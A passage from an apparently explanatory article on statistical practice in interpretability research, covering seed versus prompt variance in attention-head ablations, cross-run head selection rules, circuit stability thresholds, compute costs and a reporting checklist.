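|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 × 100 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 1 × 100 × 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 × 10 × 20 | 0.21 | – |
| 5 × 100 × 2 | 0.19 | – |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 0.17 | – |

With one seed, the seed term contributes 0.16 of the total variance of 0.18, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. Spreading the same number of measurements over five seeds halves the standard error. For a claim about one model, the seed's deviation is part of the quantity being measured, so the seed term drops out of the error variance. Adding templates is then the best way to reduce the error.

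The researcher with one seed can estimate the 0.14 from the data but not the 0.42, because measuring variation between seeds requires more than one run. Someone who also treated the 1,000 prompts as independent would report a standard error of about 0.03.

Borrowing the seed term from a different experiment is risky. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch without some of the connections that carry the residual stream past a layer's attention or MLP. This differs from ablating a head in a finished model. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.012 for the unaltered model, 0.355 without the connection past the MLP, and 0.001 without the one past attention. A researcher who ran a pilot study only on unaltered models would have had reason to think one seed was enough.

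Changing the seed doesn't capture everything that varies between laboratories, either. In a smaller model without the connection past the MLP, Babariya first measured an average loss of 1.60 over three seeds. The same three seeds on different hardware gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and a later sweep of eight seeds gave 1.58. Babariya reports all of these results but never found the cause of the discrepancy.

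### Finding the heads in each run

Averaging over seeds also requires a rule that identifies the heads in every run by what they do. For example, the rule could select the three heads in the second half of the network that attend most to the right name and raise its logit when they do. Researchers should settle the rule on one run and then apply it unchanged to the others. In each run, they should select the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.

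Xu came close to this with the six retrieval models, scoring heads in every run by how varied their output was, but the cutoff changed between runs. In the run with seed 42, the selected heads' scores rose by about 20 or more during learning, and head 0.11, with a rise of 12.0, didn't qualify. In the runs with seeds 271 and 149, heads qualified with rises of 9 to 11. The number of selected heads also ranged from four to six, and removing more heads generally does more damage. Taking the four highest-scoring heads in every run would have made the effects comparable. If no head in a run meets the rule, the report should include that run as a failure.

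### A threshold for stability, and what it costs to do better

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. They stress that the figure is tentative and that the field would have to discuss it. Their indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small scored 0.67, so it would not meet this standard.

The threshold is very strict for small sets of heads. Two sets of five pass only if they are identical, so one borderline head that is selected in some resamples but not others can make an otherwise solid result fail. Reporting how often each head is selected would be more useful. A stable result can also be wrong. A misplaced hook could produce the same wrong heads in every resample, and prompts from one template will give more consistent results than prompts from many.

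More prompts and controls usually take very little compute. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a computer without a GPU. Additional training runs take far more. Each of the BERT models from Sellam and colleagues took about 1,728 hours of processing on Google's TPU chips, or 43,200 hours for all 25, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Xu describes comparisons across seeds as prohibitively expensive for models with a billion or more parameters.

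Someone who studies a large model will usually have to limit their claims to that one model. For claims about training, researchers can use public collections such as the MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, which include models already trained from different seeds, so testing another seed only requires repeating the ablations. Researchers would need separate evidence that results from these small models apply to much larger ones.

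### A reporting checklist

Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| This model on these prompts | The exact weights and prompts; a test of the hook; the replacement value; both tokens' log-probabilities before and after ablation, for each prompt |
| This model on a task | The selection rule and the prompts behind it; results on templates kept out of selection; an interval that resamples templates; the full distribution of layer-matched random sets; the number of tests and the correction; the effect on a second task that the model can do |
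| Models trained this way | The number of independent training runs and what differed between them; a functional rule for finding the heads, fixed in advance; the effect in every run, including runs where the rule found nothing; an interval that resamples runs and templates together |
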